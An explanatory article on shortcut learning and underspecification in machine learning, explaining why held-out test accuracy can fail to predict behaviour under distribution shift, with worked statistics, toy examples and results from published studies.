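# Shortcut learning and underspecification: why test accuracy can fail to predict behaviour in deployment

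## What a held-out test score measures

Shortcut learning and underspecification are two explanations for a common failure in machine learning, in which a model scores well in testing but performs badly in use. A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on test data resembling the training data but fails when the data changes in ways the intended rule could handle. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) grouped many apparently unrelated failures under that name. A training process is underspecified when it can return many models that have the same test score but behave differently elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) argued that this causes failures which earlier explanations had missed. Both ideas imply that a test score guarantees less than its everyday use suggests.

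### Training and the random split

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input into an output. In supervised learning, developers set the parameters using examples labelled with the right answer. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021) uses Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing, each with one of ten labels, such as coat or sandal. Each picture has 28 by 28 pixels, so the model receives 784 numbers. The simplest model in the book multiplies these numbers by a table of weights, adds a constant for each label and picks the label with the highest total. The weights and constants are its 7,850 parameters. Current systems have billions of parameters, but developers set them by a similar procedure.

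Training starts from random weights. The program takes a small batch of pictures, compares the model's outputs with the labels and computes a loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. It then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this until it has gone through the whole collection several times. A number called the random seed fixes the arbitrary choices in this process, such as the initial weights and the order of the pictures. If a developer changes only the seed, training will generally end at different weights.

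Many large models are trained in two stages. Pretraining uses a large, general dataset, such as text or images from the web. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller set of examples for one task.

A feature is any property of the input that a model's decision can depend on, such as the brightness of one pixel, the outline of a sleeve, or the share of the picture that is black. In modern neural networks, training, rather than the developers, determines which features affect the model's decisions. Developers usually find out which ones do only afterwards, if at all.

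Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers a model gives on data that developers kept out of training but took from the same source as the training data. Developers measure it because accuracy on the training examples is a poor guide to accuracy on new ones. A program that only stored the training pictures with their labels would score 100% on them but would have to guess at every new picture. Fashion-MNIST, for example, has 60,000 pictures for training and reserves another 10,000 for testing. Careful developers also set aside a validation set, which they use to compare settings and designs so that the test set stays untouched until the end. Papers also call held-out accuracy "test accuracy" or, when it is measured on the validation set, "validation accuracy".

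Testing models on held-out data is older than deep learning. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, find many of the practice's principles in a 1959 doctoral thesis on handwritten characters by Bill Highleyman, who shared his dataset with other researchers by post. Held-out testing became a norm in the late 1980s through DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department. Researchers had promised the agency machine translation and computer vision within a few years and had not delivered, so DARPA needed a way to tell whether the research it funded was making progress. It set a concrete problem, published the training data and scored every entry on data that the entrants had not seen. Public rankings of models on shared test sets, known as benchmarks, grew out of this method.

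### How close the score comes to the true accuracy

Statisticians describe a source of data as a distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible pair of input and label. When developers split one collection at random into training and test sets, both sets come from the same distribution. The test data are then called in-distribution, or i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed).

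A finished model's true in-distribution accuracy, *a*, is the probability that it gets a fresh example from this distribution right. If the test examples had no influence on the model, each one is such a fresh example, so the model gets it right with probability *a*, and the expected share of right answers over the whole test set is also *a*. The score is therefore unbiased, meaning that over many random test sets it would average out at the true value. This holds however the model works, so the estimate is as sound for a network that has learned the outlines of garments as for one that relies on the number of dark pixels. D'Amour and colleagues point out that this kind of evaluation takes no account of which sort of rule the model has learned.

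Any single test set may still happen to be easier or harder than average. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 limits how far luck can carry the score. For a test set of *n* independent examples and any margin ε,

P( |score − *a*| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2*n*ε²).

To get a 95% confidence statement, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for the margin:

ε = √( ln(2/0.05) / 2*n* ).

With 10,000 test examples, the margin of error is √(ln 40 / 20,000) ≈ 0.0136, so the true in-distribution accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of the score, with 95% confidence. For a model that scores 95%, the interval is roughly 93.6% to 96.4%. On average, at least 95 of every 100 test sets give an interval that contains the true accuracy.

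The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, from 13.6 points for 100 examples to 4.3 points for 1,000 and 0.4 points for 100,000. Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it has to hold whatever the true accuracy is. Scores vary less from one test set to the next when the accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. The standard normal approximation takes this into account, and gives a margin of about 0.4 points for a model with 95% accuracy and 10,000 examples. On either calculation, a test set of ordinary size measures in-distribution accuracy fairly precisely.

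The calculation assumes one model and one look at the test set. Zhang and colleagues describe two ways ordinary practice departs from this. First, a team may score many models on the same test set. If it scores twenty, each with a 5% chance of a misleading result, it should not be surprised if one score misleads. A simple correction divides the 5% among the twenty models, which widens the margin at 10,000 examples from 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points. Second, and harder to correct, developers may use their first model's score to design a second model. The test data have then influenced the second model, so the argument for an unbiased estimate no longer applies as it stands. The theoretical worst case is very bad, though they add that it may be too pessimistic about practice. They advise consulting a test set rarely and, in a series of contests, reusing each old test set only as a validation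 set.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The discussion so far covers only new examples from the same distribution. A distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the training data and the distribution of the inputs a model later receives. Inputs from a different distribution are called out-of-distribution.

Distribution shifts come in several forms. The inputs may change while the correct answer for each input stays the same, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs is given cartoons of them. The frequency of the labels may change, as when a disease becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same. The meaning of a label may also change. For example, the usual word for a soft drink differs between regions of the United States, so the right output for a translation system depends on where its users live.

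A shift can also be present from the start because of how the data were collected. Zhang and colleagues recall a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to obtain, so the company used students from a university campus as its healthy group. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly because they also differed in age, hormone levels, diet and alcohol consumption. A random split would have put these differences into both the training and the test data, so the test score would have been excellent. That score would have been accurate for more samples collected in the same way, but of very little use to a doctor trying to tell sick older men from healthy ones.

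How far can accuracy move under a shift? In general, the only limit comes from the total variation distance between the two distributions. *Moment-Based Domain Adaptation* (2020) gives the standard definition. For distributions P and Q, it is the largest gap between the probabilities that they assign to the same event:

d(P, Q) = sup |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all events A.

The distance d(P, Q) is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no overlap. A model's accuracy on P is the probability under P of the event that the model gets an example right, and its accuracy on Q is the probability of the same event under Q. The two accuracies therefore cannot differ by more than d(P, Q). If the distributions do not overlap, the bound allows any accuracy from 0% to 100%, whatever the test score was.

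A milder shift shows the size of the problem better. Suppose that a model has 95% accuracy on the training distribution. In deployment, 90% of its inputs come from that distribution and 10% are of a kind that never occurred in the training or test data, perhaps because a new model of camera has come into use. Write *r* for the model's accuracy on the new kind. Then

accuracy in deployment = 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × *r* = 85.5% + 0.1 × *r*.

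The held-out score contains no information about *r*, which can be anything from 0% to 100%. Accuracy in deployment can therefore be anywhere from 85.5% to 95.5%, or from 9.5 points below the held-out score to 0.5 points above it.

The total variation distance in this example is 0.1, so the general bound alone only places deployment accuracy between 85% and 100%. The direct calculation is tighter because it uses the known accuracy on the familiar 90%. In *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity*, Siry, Webster and colleagues (2020) derive a bound that extends this approach to any pair of distributions. It uses the measured error rate to limit errors on the probability mass that the two distributions share, and assumes that the model is always wrong on the mass that only the new distribution has. In the example, the error rate is therefore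 at most 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%, which gives the same minimum accuracy as the direct calculation, 85.5%.

A bigger test set of the old kind barely narrows the range for deployment accuracy. If the 95% was measured on 10,000 examples, Hoeffding's margin of 1.4 points widens the range slightly, to between 84.3% and 96.7%. A million test examples would remove almost all of this widening, but the ten points that come from *r* would remain. Labelled examples of the new kind would narrow the range, as would knowing which features the model relies on.

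The lower end of this range is a worst case, not a forecast. A classifier trained on photographs will usually get some of the cartoons right. Siry and colleagues call bounds of this type pessimistic because they allow a model's errors to fall where they do the most damage, and add that nobody can estimate the total variation distance efficiently from a finite sample. In most applications, the developers know neither *r* nor the proportion of new inputs. The range is all that follows from the score alone, and any more confident claim about deployment needs other evidence.

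### Three questions for one number

People use a held-out score to answer at least three questions: how accurate the model is on similar data, which of two models is better, and how often a model will fail in use. Freiesleben and Zezulka offer a useful way to distinguish these questions. They treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument, like a psychological test, and hold that its scores support a conclusion only when combined with assumptions that someone must state and defend.

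Inferring a model's accuracy on similar data requires fewer assumptions than any other conclusion drawn from a held-out test score. The test examples must be independent of the model and drawn independently from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. A careful developer can meet all three conditions, and Hoeffding's inequality then bounds how far the test score is likely to be from the model's accuracy on that distribution.

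With 10,000 examples, Hoeffding's bound gives each score a margin of 1.4 points, so it cannot rank two models that score 95.0% and 94.5%. Analysing the examples on which the two models disagree sometimes can. Zhang and colleagues remark that thousands of papers a year emphasise improvements of one point or less on test sets of about this size. Even a statistically reliable ranking holds only for the distribution from which the test set was drawn. In the camera example, a model with a true in-distribution accuracy of 94% will do better in deployment than one with 95% if its accuracy on the new inputs is more than nine points higher. Two models that tie at 95% may also have quite different values of *r*, say 90% and 20%, which would give them accuracies of 94.5% and 87.5% in deployment. A training process that can return either of these models is called underspecified.

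A model's failure rate in deployment depends on the inputs it receives and on what counts as a failure. Accuracy weighs every error equally. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that scores on WeatherBench, a benchmark for global weather forecasts, can guide a policymaker's choice between forecasting models only if they reflect the consequences of decisions based on the forecasts. A model with a better average score might still be worse on the few storms that matter most. The number of test examples also severely limits claims about rare and serious failures, even without distribution shift.

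Deployment can also cause the shift by itself. Zhang and colleagues imagine a lender whose model associates Oxford shoes with repayment and trainers with default. The pattern may be real, and it would also appear in held-out data from a random split. Once the lender grants loans on that basis, applicants learn to wear Oxfords, and the shoes no longer predict who will repay.

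## Shortcuts: rules that pass the test and fail elsewhere

If the start-up's blood test had learned to tell students from older men, its rule would have been what Geirhos and colleagues call a shortcut. They define the term by sorting the rules a model could learn into four nested sets, and illustrate it with a toy task where a network classifies pictures as stars or moons.

### Stars and moons

The largest set contains every possible rule. One such rule answers "star" whenever the picture contains a white pixel, and it fails even on the training data because pictures of moons contain white pixels too. The next set contains the rules that get the training pictures right, and the set within that contains the rules that also get new pictures from the same distribution right. The innermost set contains the intended rule, which here is to classify by shape. Shortcuts pass the in-distribution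 test but fall outside the innermost set because they fail where the intended rule would succeed.

In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. A model could therefore solve both the training set and the in-distribution test using shape, location or the number of white pixels. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple three-layer network, which easily classified new pictures with the same layout. When they tested it on pictures in which location was no longer correlated with shape, its accuracy dropped to the level of random guessing, because it had learned to classify by location.

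The training data did not favour shape, since all three rules fitted it equally well. The network's design did matter, because a convolutional network, which applies the same small pattern detectors across the whole picture, could not have taken this shortcut. The choice of test also matters. Pictures with random sizes would have exposed a rule that counts white pixels, but the location rule would have passed.

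Under this definition, a failure counts as a shortcut failure only if the intended rule would have avoided it. For example, a network will give some answer to a picture of random noise, but no answer is right, so the one it gives is not evidence of a shortcut.

### Overfitting, leakage, contamination and adversarial examples

Overfitting means learning a rule that fits the training examples but not new ones from the same source. A network could overfit the stars and moons by memorising a few stray pixels in each training picture. Developers would notice its poor held-out score, whereas a network that learns a shortcut gets a good one.

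Label leakage occurs when the inputs contain information about the answer that will be missing when the model is in use. Suppose a hospital wants to predict on admission which patients have pneumonia, but its training records include the antibiotics that doctors prescribed after the diagnosis. A model can score very well by using the prescriptions, and then fail on new patients, who have none yet. This shortcut comes from a mistake in preparing the data, and deleting one column removes it. Many other shortcuts involve no such mistake. For example, a model can learn to identify cows in photos by the grass around them, because cows spend much of their time on grass.

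Test-set contamination means that the training data includes test examples or close copies of them. For instance, the web pages used to train a language model may include a benchmark's questions and answers. The test score then no longer reliably estimates even in-distribution accuracy, as it still would if the model had only learned a shortcut.

A problem similar to contamination, but milder, occurs in research on predicting which optimisation algorithm will do best on a given mathematical function. One common test puts variants of the same 24 functions in both the training and the test set, so a model can score well by recognising the function. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, scored predictions with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. When the training and test sets shared functions,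 their models scored up to 0.85. When they tested on a function kept out of training, the median score was negative in every condition.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. For example, an attacker might adjust the pixels in a photograph of a car until a network that had classified it correctly changes its answer. A shortcut is a rule that can fail even on ordinary photographs that nobody has altered. Geirhos and colleagues note that adversarial changes alter patterns that people cannot see but that predict the label well, and they regard adversarial examples as at least partly a result of shortcut learning.

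### Older names for the problem

Researchers knew the problem under other names long before 2020. "Dataset bias" refers to regularities in a dataset, such as the grass in most pictures of cows. The "Clever Hans effect" is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was using signals unrelated to the sums, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes.

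Psychologists who study animals speak of "unintended cue learning". Geirhos and colleagues tell of rats that learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by subtle differences in the colour of its walls. This was surprising, because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were in fact smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell. Geirhos and colleagues heard the story through personal communication, so it is an anecdote and not a published result. As with the stars and moons, success showed that the rats had some usable cue, but only a test that separated colour from smell could show which one.

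### Three hard cases

The background of a photograph is often real evidence about the object, whereas in the toy task shape alone determines the answer. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured how much the background contributes. They cut objects out of pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, filled in the holes and pasted the objects onto other backgrounds. Six representative models correctly named the missing object from the background alone 13.3% of the time on average, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. Replacing the natural background with a plain one lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 percentage points.

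*Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for such correlations, treats a cue as a shortcut if it can trigger a class by itself, when no object of that class is in the picture. By that standard, the 13.3% is enough to call this reliance a shortcut. The standard seems too strict for a model that must choose one of 1,000 labels for every picture, because with no object in view, the scene is the best evidence available.

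Mismatched backgrounds are a better test because the object is in full view, so a rule that depended only on the object would be unaffected. Bersch and colleagues found that accuracy fell in all 35 of their models as the pasted object became less like the one that belonged in the scene, with a drop of roughly 9 to 19 points between the most and least similar pairs. Pasting is unlikely to explain this drop, because both groups of pairs used pasted objects. The models rely on the background more than the intended rule would, but they still use the object.

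People also use context. Studies reviewed in *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019) found that people detect objects faster and more accurately against a familiar background. In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested people and models on the same computer-generated rooms, where a mug might float in mid-air or a microwave might stand in a bathroom. They report that context had a pronounced influence on both. Even so, relying on context can be unsafe. Geirhos and colleagues point out that missing context affects people's answers much less than models' answers.

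Researchers list some language cues as spurious even though readers need them. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The differential will not grow" contradicts "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". Researchers often list "not" as a spurious feature because many contradictions in the training data contain it, but a model that ignored the word could not tell that this example is a contradiction.

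Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate two properties of such a cue. The probability of necessity is the chance that replacing the cue would change the label, among examples that have both. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the cue would produce the label, among examples that have neither. For a cue *x* and a label *y*, with Y(·) for the label an example would have after the change,

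PN = P( Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y )

PS = P( Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y ).

A director's name in a film review is low on both necessity and sufficiency, so a model judging whether the review is favourable should ignore it. The word "not" is high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a model should read it together with the rest of the sentence. When Joshi and colleagues removed necessary cues of this kind from a model's internal representation, its performance fell significantly. The shortcut in this case is the rule "if 'not' appears, answer contradiction", not the use of the word itself.

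A cue may also be valid everywhere anyone will use the model. In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) imagine a hospital that builds a model to find patients at high risk of a contagious infection. The model helps staff prevent outbreaks there but performs poorly at a partner hospital, because the first hospital has a programme to control antibiotic use and the partner has none, so the patterns in the first hospital's data do not carry over. Futoma and colleagues argue that the first hospital should keep using its model. This seems right, because the failure at the partner matters, and the rule counts as a shortcut, only if the model has to work at both hospitals.

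Even then the cue must stay valid over time. If the first hospital ended its antibiotic programme, the model could fail there too. Futoma and colleagues therefore want every clinical model tested on later patients at the place that uses it. A letter in *Nature Medicine*, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023), went further and proposed repeated local checks instead of a test at other hospitals.

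### The dispute over "spurious"

The hospital example shows that a correlation can be harmless for one purpose and a defect for another. This makes it hard to define shortcuts by the spurious correlations they use. In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other. Bell and Wang (2026), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers and found that machine-learning researchers rarely use the word in this sense.

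| Why a correlation counts as spurious | Papers | Share of 287 |
|---|---|---|
| It does not hold on new data | 126 | 44% |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 104 | 36% |
| It is socially or ethically harmful, or leads to harm | 80 | 28% |
| A person would not use it | 53 | 18% |
| It is not causal | 12 | 4% |

Some papers gave more than one reason for criticising a rule. These reasons often lead to the same judgement, and almost any of them would count against a model that infers pneumonia from a hospital's metal marker on an X-ray. But they can also conflict. A model could keep predicting tides correctly from the brightness of the night, because both depend on the phase of the moon, even though moonlight does not cause tides. Online abuse often mentions minority groups, and this correlation is stable, but a filter that relies on it will also remove harmless posts. A rule that classifies animals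 by texture and ignores shape is unlike human vision, but developers of medical systems may want a model that improves on human judgement.

Bell and Wang conclude that whether a correlation is spurious often depends on what the developer or user expects and is rarely a property of the data. Asking for rules that generalise does not avoid the problem, because no rule works on every distribution and researchers rarely say which distributions they mean. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021) had already left it to each analyst to judge which dependencies are spurious for a particular use, and Geirhos and colleagues wrote that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) still found no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature.

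The objection is right that we can't list a dataset's spurious features without saying what the model is for. It is weaker against the definition of a shortcut, which already refers to an intended rule. Someone has to choose that rule and the range of settings in which it must work, and people may reasonably disagree about both. Once both are chosen, it is a factual question whether a particular model fails where the intended rule would succeed. Someone who wanted to sort the toy pictures by location would have set a different task, but the network would still fail to recognise a star that had moved.

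Some tasks have a purpose that is not open to dispute, such as predicting which of two optimisation algorithms will win on a given problem. Tanaka and colleagues studied two algorithms that only compare values to see which is smaller. Stretching the values unevenly while keeping their order cannot affect these algorithms, and the result of comparing the two was exactly the same after stretching on all 240 test problems. A model that predicted the winner scored 0.85 on the original problems and 0.23 on the stretched ones. A second model, restricted to features that stretching cannot change, scored 0.45 on both. The model with the better test score was relying on information that the algorithms do not use.

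### When reliance on a spurious feature must raise the error

Tanaka and colleagues also prove a result about the harm such reliance causes. They use two conditions to split a model's input into a core part and a spurious part. In training, the spurious part carries information about the target *y* that the core part lacks, but in deployment it is statistically independent of *y* given the core part.

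Write *h* for the model's prediction and *h̄* for the average of *h* over the values that the spurious part takes in deployment, with the core part held fixed. Then the expected squared error in deployment is

E[(h − y)²] = E[(h̄ − y)²] + E[(h − h̄)²].

The equation follows from writing h − y as (h − h̄) + (h̄ − y) and squaring it, which gives the two terms on the right plus a cross term, 2(h − h̄)(h̄ − y). For a fixed core part, h − h̄ varies only with the spurious part, which is independent of y, so the expected value of the product is the product of the expected values. The expected value of h − h̄ is zero by the definition of h̄, so the cross term averages to zero. The last term in the equation is the error that the spurious part adds, and it is positive whenever the spurious part changes the prediction with nonzero probability.

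For example, suppose the target is the sum of two independent numbers, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature equals the first number. The spurious feature always equals the second number in training, but in deployment it is a coin flip between +1 and −1. A model that adds the two features has no error on held-out data. In deployment it is right half the time and off by 2 otherwise, so its mean squared error is 2. Averaging out the spurious feature leaves a model that outputs only the first number, and its mean squared error is 1 in both settings. The most accurate rule on the training distribution must use the spurious feature, so the model with the better held-out score does worse in deployment.

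The result depends on the spurious feature losing all its extra information in deployment. If the feature still matches the second number in a share *p* of cases, the error of the model that uses it is 4(1 − *p*), which is below 1 when *p* is above 75%. A background that usually fits its object can be worth using for the same reason. Tanaka and colleagues acknowledge that the features in their experiment mix valid and invalid information, so the proof covers only the information that loses its relation to the target.

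The comparison is also between a model and the same model with the spurious part averaged out, so it does not show that a new model trained without the feature would do better. The new model might make poor use of the core part. The result also concerns squared error, not accuracy. A classifier's confidence may vary with the background without ever changing the predicted class, which leaves its accuracy the same.

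## Underspecification: many models with one score

In the example with two numbers, the most accurate rule on the training distribution had to use the spurious feature. In the stars-and-moons task, however, the network classified by location even though classifying by shape would have scored just as well. D'Amour and colleagues studied cases like this, in which an arbitrary choice such as the random seed can determine which rule the model learns.

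### The near-optimal set

They use the word "pipeline" for everything that turns a dataset into a finished model, including the design of the network, the training procedure and the check on held-out data. A pipeline searches for a model *f* with a low expected loss on the training distribution P,

R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(X), Y) ], for (X, Y) from P,

where ℓ is the loss on one example. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R(f) is the error rate, so a low loss means a high in-distribution accuracy. The near-optimal set F* contains every model that the pipeline could return and whose expected loss is about as low as the best. The pipeline is underspecified if F* contains many models.

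Algebra has a simpler version of the problem. The equation x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions, and a program that searches for one will return whichever its starting point leads to. All the solutions are equally correct, but x − y could be any number, depending on which one the program returns.

Underspecification is harmless if the models in F* behave alike wherever people use them. For example, two networks can have different weights and still give the same output for every input. If the models in F* differ on new inputs, one may work well in deployment, but selecting only by held-out performance will not favour it over the others.

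The idea predates the term "underspecification". In 2001, Leo Breiman called it the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) explains the effect as several competing models describing the same data equally accurately. Fisher and colleagues later defined the "Rashomon set", another name for the near-optimal set. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), they showed that a feature's importance can vary substantially between models in the set, and Semenova and colleagues found that such sets are large in practice.

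Equally accurate models can also give different answers about the same case, which *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) named predictive multiplicity. Two models with 95% accuracy can disagree on as many as 10% of inputs if they never make the same mistake. Models that agree on every yes-or-no answer may still differ in their risk estimates. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an example in which two competing models estimate the risk for the same case at 9.3% and 40.0%. Predictive multiplicity is now a large subject, and 35% of the papers covered by the review *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) deal with it. Most of this work compares models on data like their training data, whereas D'Amour and colleagues asked what happens to equally good models when the data changes.

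### Two features with equal scores

Suppose a classifier has to choose between two equally common labels. The intended feature indicates the right label 90% of the time. So does a cue such as the background of a photograph, and for a given label, the cue's errors are independent of the intended feature's errors. A model that uses only the intended feature and a model that uses only the cue both score 90% on held-out data.

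Combining the two features does not improve accuracy. Both are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%. They disagree in the remaining 18%, where each is right half the time, so no rule can be expected to get more than half of them right. The best possible accuracy is therefore 81% + 9% = 90%. The near-optimal set contains every rule that follows the two features when they agree, whatever it does when they disagree.

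If the cue becomes no better than chance in deployment, the model that follows the intended feature still gets 90%, while the model that follows the cue gets 50%. A model that chooses between the features at random when they disagree gets 70%, because both features are right in 45% of cases and it gets half of the 50% where they disagree.

| Rule | Held-out accuracy, cue right 90% of the time | Held-out accuracy, cue right 95% of the time | Accuracy in deployment, cue at chance |
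|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the intended feature | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Follow the cue | 90% | 95% | 50% |
| Flip a coin when they disagree | 90% | 92.5% | 70% |

The third row also shows a risk of averaging. Developers often combine the predictions of several equally good models because this tends to raise held-out accuracy, but if half of the models follow the cue, the combination can end up with the coin-flipper's 70%. D'Amour and colleagues note that averaging over near-optimal models may do worse under a shift than using one carefully chosen model.

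If the cue is right 95% of the time in training, the most accurate rule must follow it when the features disagree, because the cue is then right about twice as often as the intended feature (9.5% of all cases against 4.5%). The intended rule is five points worse on held-out data and is no longer in the near-optimal set. This is structural conflict, in which the most accurate rule on the training distribution is not the intended one. One of D'Amour and colleagues' examples is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things about the patient that the photograph did not show, so the most accurate rule had to use the ink.

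Underspecification and structural conflict show up differently when a model is retrained, and they need different remedies. Developers who train the same model ten times should expect all ten to have the same defect under structural conflict, whereas the ten may behave differently under underspecification. Making the model ignore the cue lowers held-out accuracy by five points in the 95% case and not at all in the 90% case. The boundary is less sharp in practice, because someone has to decide how small a difference in accuracy counts as equal. If the cue were right 90.5% of the time, the intended rule would be half a point less accurate than the best rule, a difference that might be too small to detect with a test set of 10,000 examples.

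### Forecasting an epidemic from its first weeks

The problem does not need a large network. D'Amour and colleagues demonstrate it with a model that has only two adjustable numbers, the SIR model of an epidemic. It divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected and R who have recovered. The transmission rate β is the number of people that one infected person would infect per day if everyone else were susceptible, and D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. Then

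dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

dR/dt = I/D.

At the start of an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I. Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. Early case counts determine this difference, but many pairs of β and D give the same value.

For example, a transmission rate of 0.3 with 5 infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 per day. A transmission rate of 0.15 with 20 infectious days gives 0.15 − 0.05, which is also 0.1. Infections double about every seven days under either pair, so both fit the early counts equally well. Testing on held-out early days would not distinguish them, because both pairs would predict those days correctly too.

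They differ in what happens later. One infected person infects βD others at the start, which is 1.5 people for the first pair and 3 for the second. Infections peak when S has fallen to N/(βD), the point at which each infected person infects just one other. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives the share of the population that is infected at that moment:

peak share = 1 − (1 + ln βD) / βD.

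The peak is about 6% for the first pair and 30% for the second. A health service that planned for the lower peak could face almost five times as many patients as it expected.

D'Amour and colleagues generated their case counts from the SIR model itself, so the form of the model was exactly right and only β and D were unknown. They fitted both numbers to the early counts by gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks, changing only the starting value of D between runs. The forecasts differed widely, and two that they plot have peaks orders of magnitude apart. Epidemiologists who advise governments avoid this problem by using other evidence, such as estimating D from data on the course of the virus in patients and β from data on contacts between people.

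### When the data cannot choose between parameters

Modern neural networks often have more parameters than training examples, so many parameter settings can fit the training data perfectly. D'Amour and colleagues mathematically analysed a simple network of this kind, with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and fixed. Training sets only the outgoing weights. They let the numbers of examples and neurons and the size of the input grow without limit in fixed proportions. In that limit, two networks with different random weights have the same in-distribution error, but their outputs differ almost as much as that error allows.

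For any one of these networks, adding a certain small constant to every input can triple the error, while barely affecting a network with different random weights. The constant is a worst case, chosen using the first network's weights. The result therefore proves that models with equal scores can have different weaknesses, but not that ordinary shifts will expose them.

A study of genetic data is closer to an ordinary distribution shift. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up small contributions from many genetic variants. Many variants are so strongly correlated that it is hard to tell from the data which ones cause the trait. Geneticists therefore sort correlated variants into clusters and keep one from each. D'Amour and colleagues used records from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, to build 1,000 scores for the pressure inside the eye, each with a different choice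 of variants.

All 1,000 scores did about equally well on British participants, including those held out of training. Their performance varied far more on participants whom the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was 0.135, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones, so a developer who picked the best score on British data would have learned almost nothing about which one to use for the other group. A standard method for choosing variants produced a score that was slightly better than the others on British participants and no better on the rest.

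### Fifty copies of one image classifier

Nobody can write down the near-optimal set of a deep network, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled from it. They trained the same network many times, changing only something trivial such as the random seed, and confirmed that the held-out scores were almost equal. Then they ran stress tests, which evaluate a model on inputs chosen to reveal which features it relies on. They asked how much the results differed between runs, whether held-out accuracy predicted those differences, and whether the differences were systematic.

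Their first network was ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, which they trained 50 times on ImageNet. The second was a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, which they fine-tuned on ImageNet 30 times. One stress test, ImageNet-C, applies corruptions such as blur to ImageNet pictures. Another, ObjectNet, consists of new photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the average accuracy across runs, with the standard deviation in brackets, in percentage points.

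| Test pictures | ResNet-50, 50 runs | Pretrained network, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, held out | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 runs' accuracy varied about twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on the held-out set. If the scores follow a bell curve, about one run in six gets more than 22% of the pixelated pictures right and one in six gets less than 17%. Held-out accuracy did not predict which runs these would be, since every confidence interval for its correlation with accuracy on corrupted pictures included zero. Pretraining on 300 million images raised all the averages, but the runs still differed.

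Part of any such spread is noise from the finite test set. To measure this noise, Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained one network 60,000 times with different random seeds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks averaged 94.42% on the 10,000 test pictures, and some exceeded 95%. Jordan then split the test pictures into two halves and found that an advantage on one half hardly carried over to the other. The quarter of the networks that did best on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 percentage points.

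Jordan also found a way to subtract the noise. Let εᵢ be the share of networks that get test picture *i* wrong. If each network's errors on different pictures are independent, the variance of the test score across networks should be

(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ),

and any variance beyond this comes from real differences in quality. For CIFAR-10 the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points and the observed value was 0.149. The small excess implies that the networks' true accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points.

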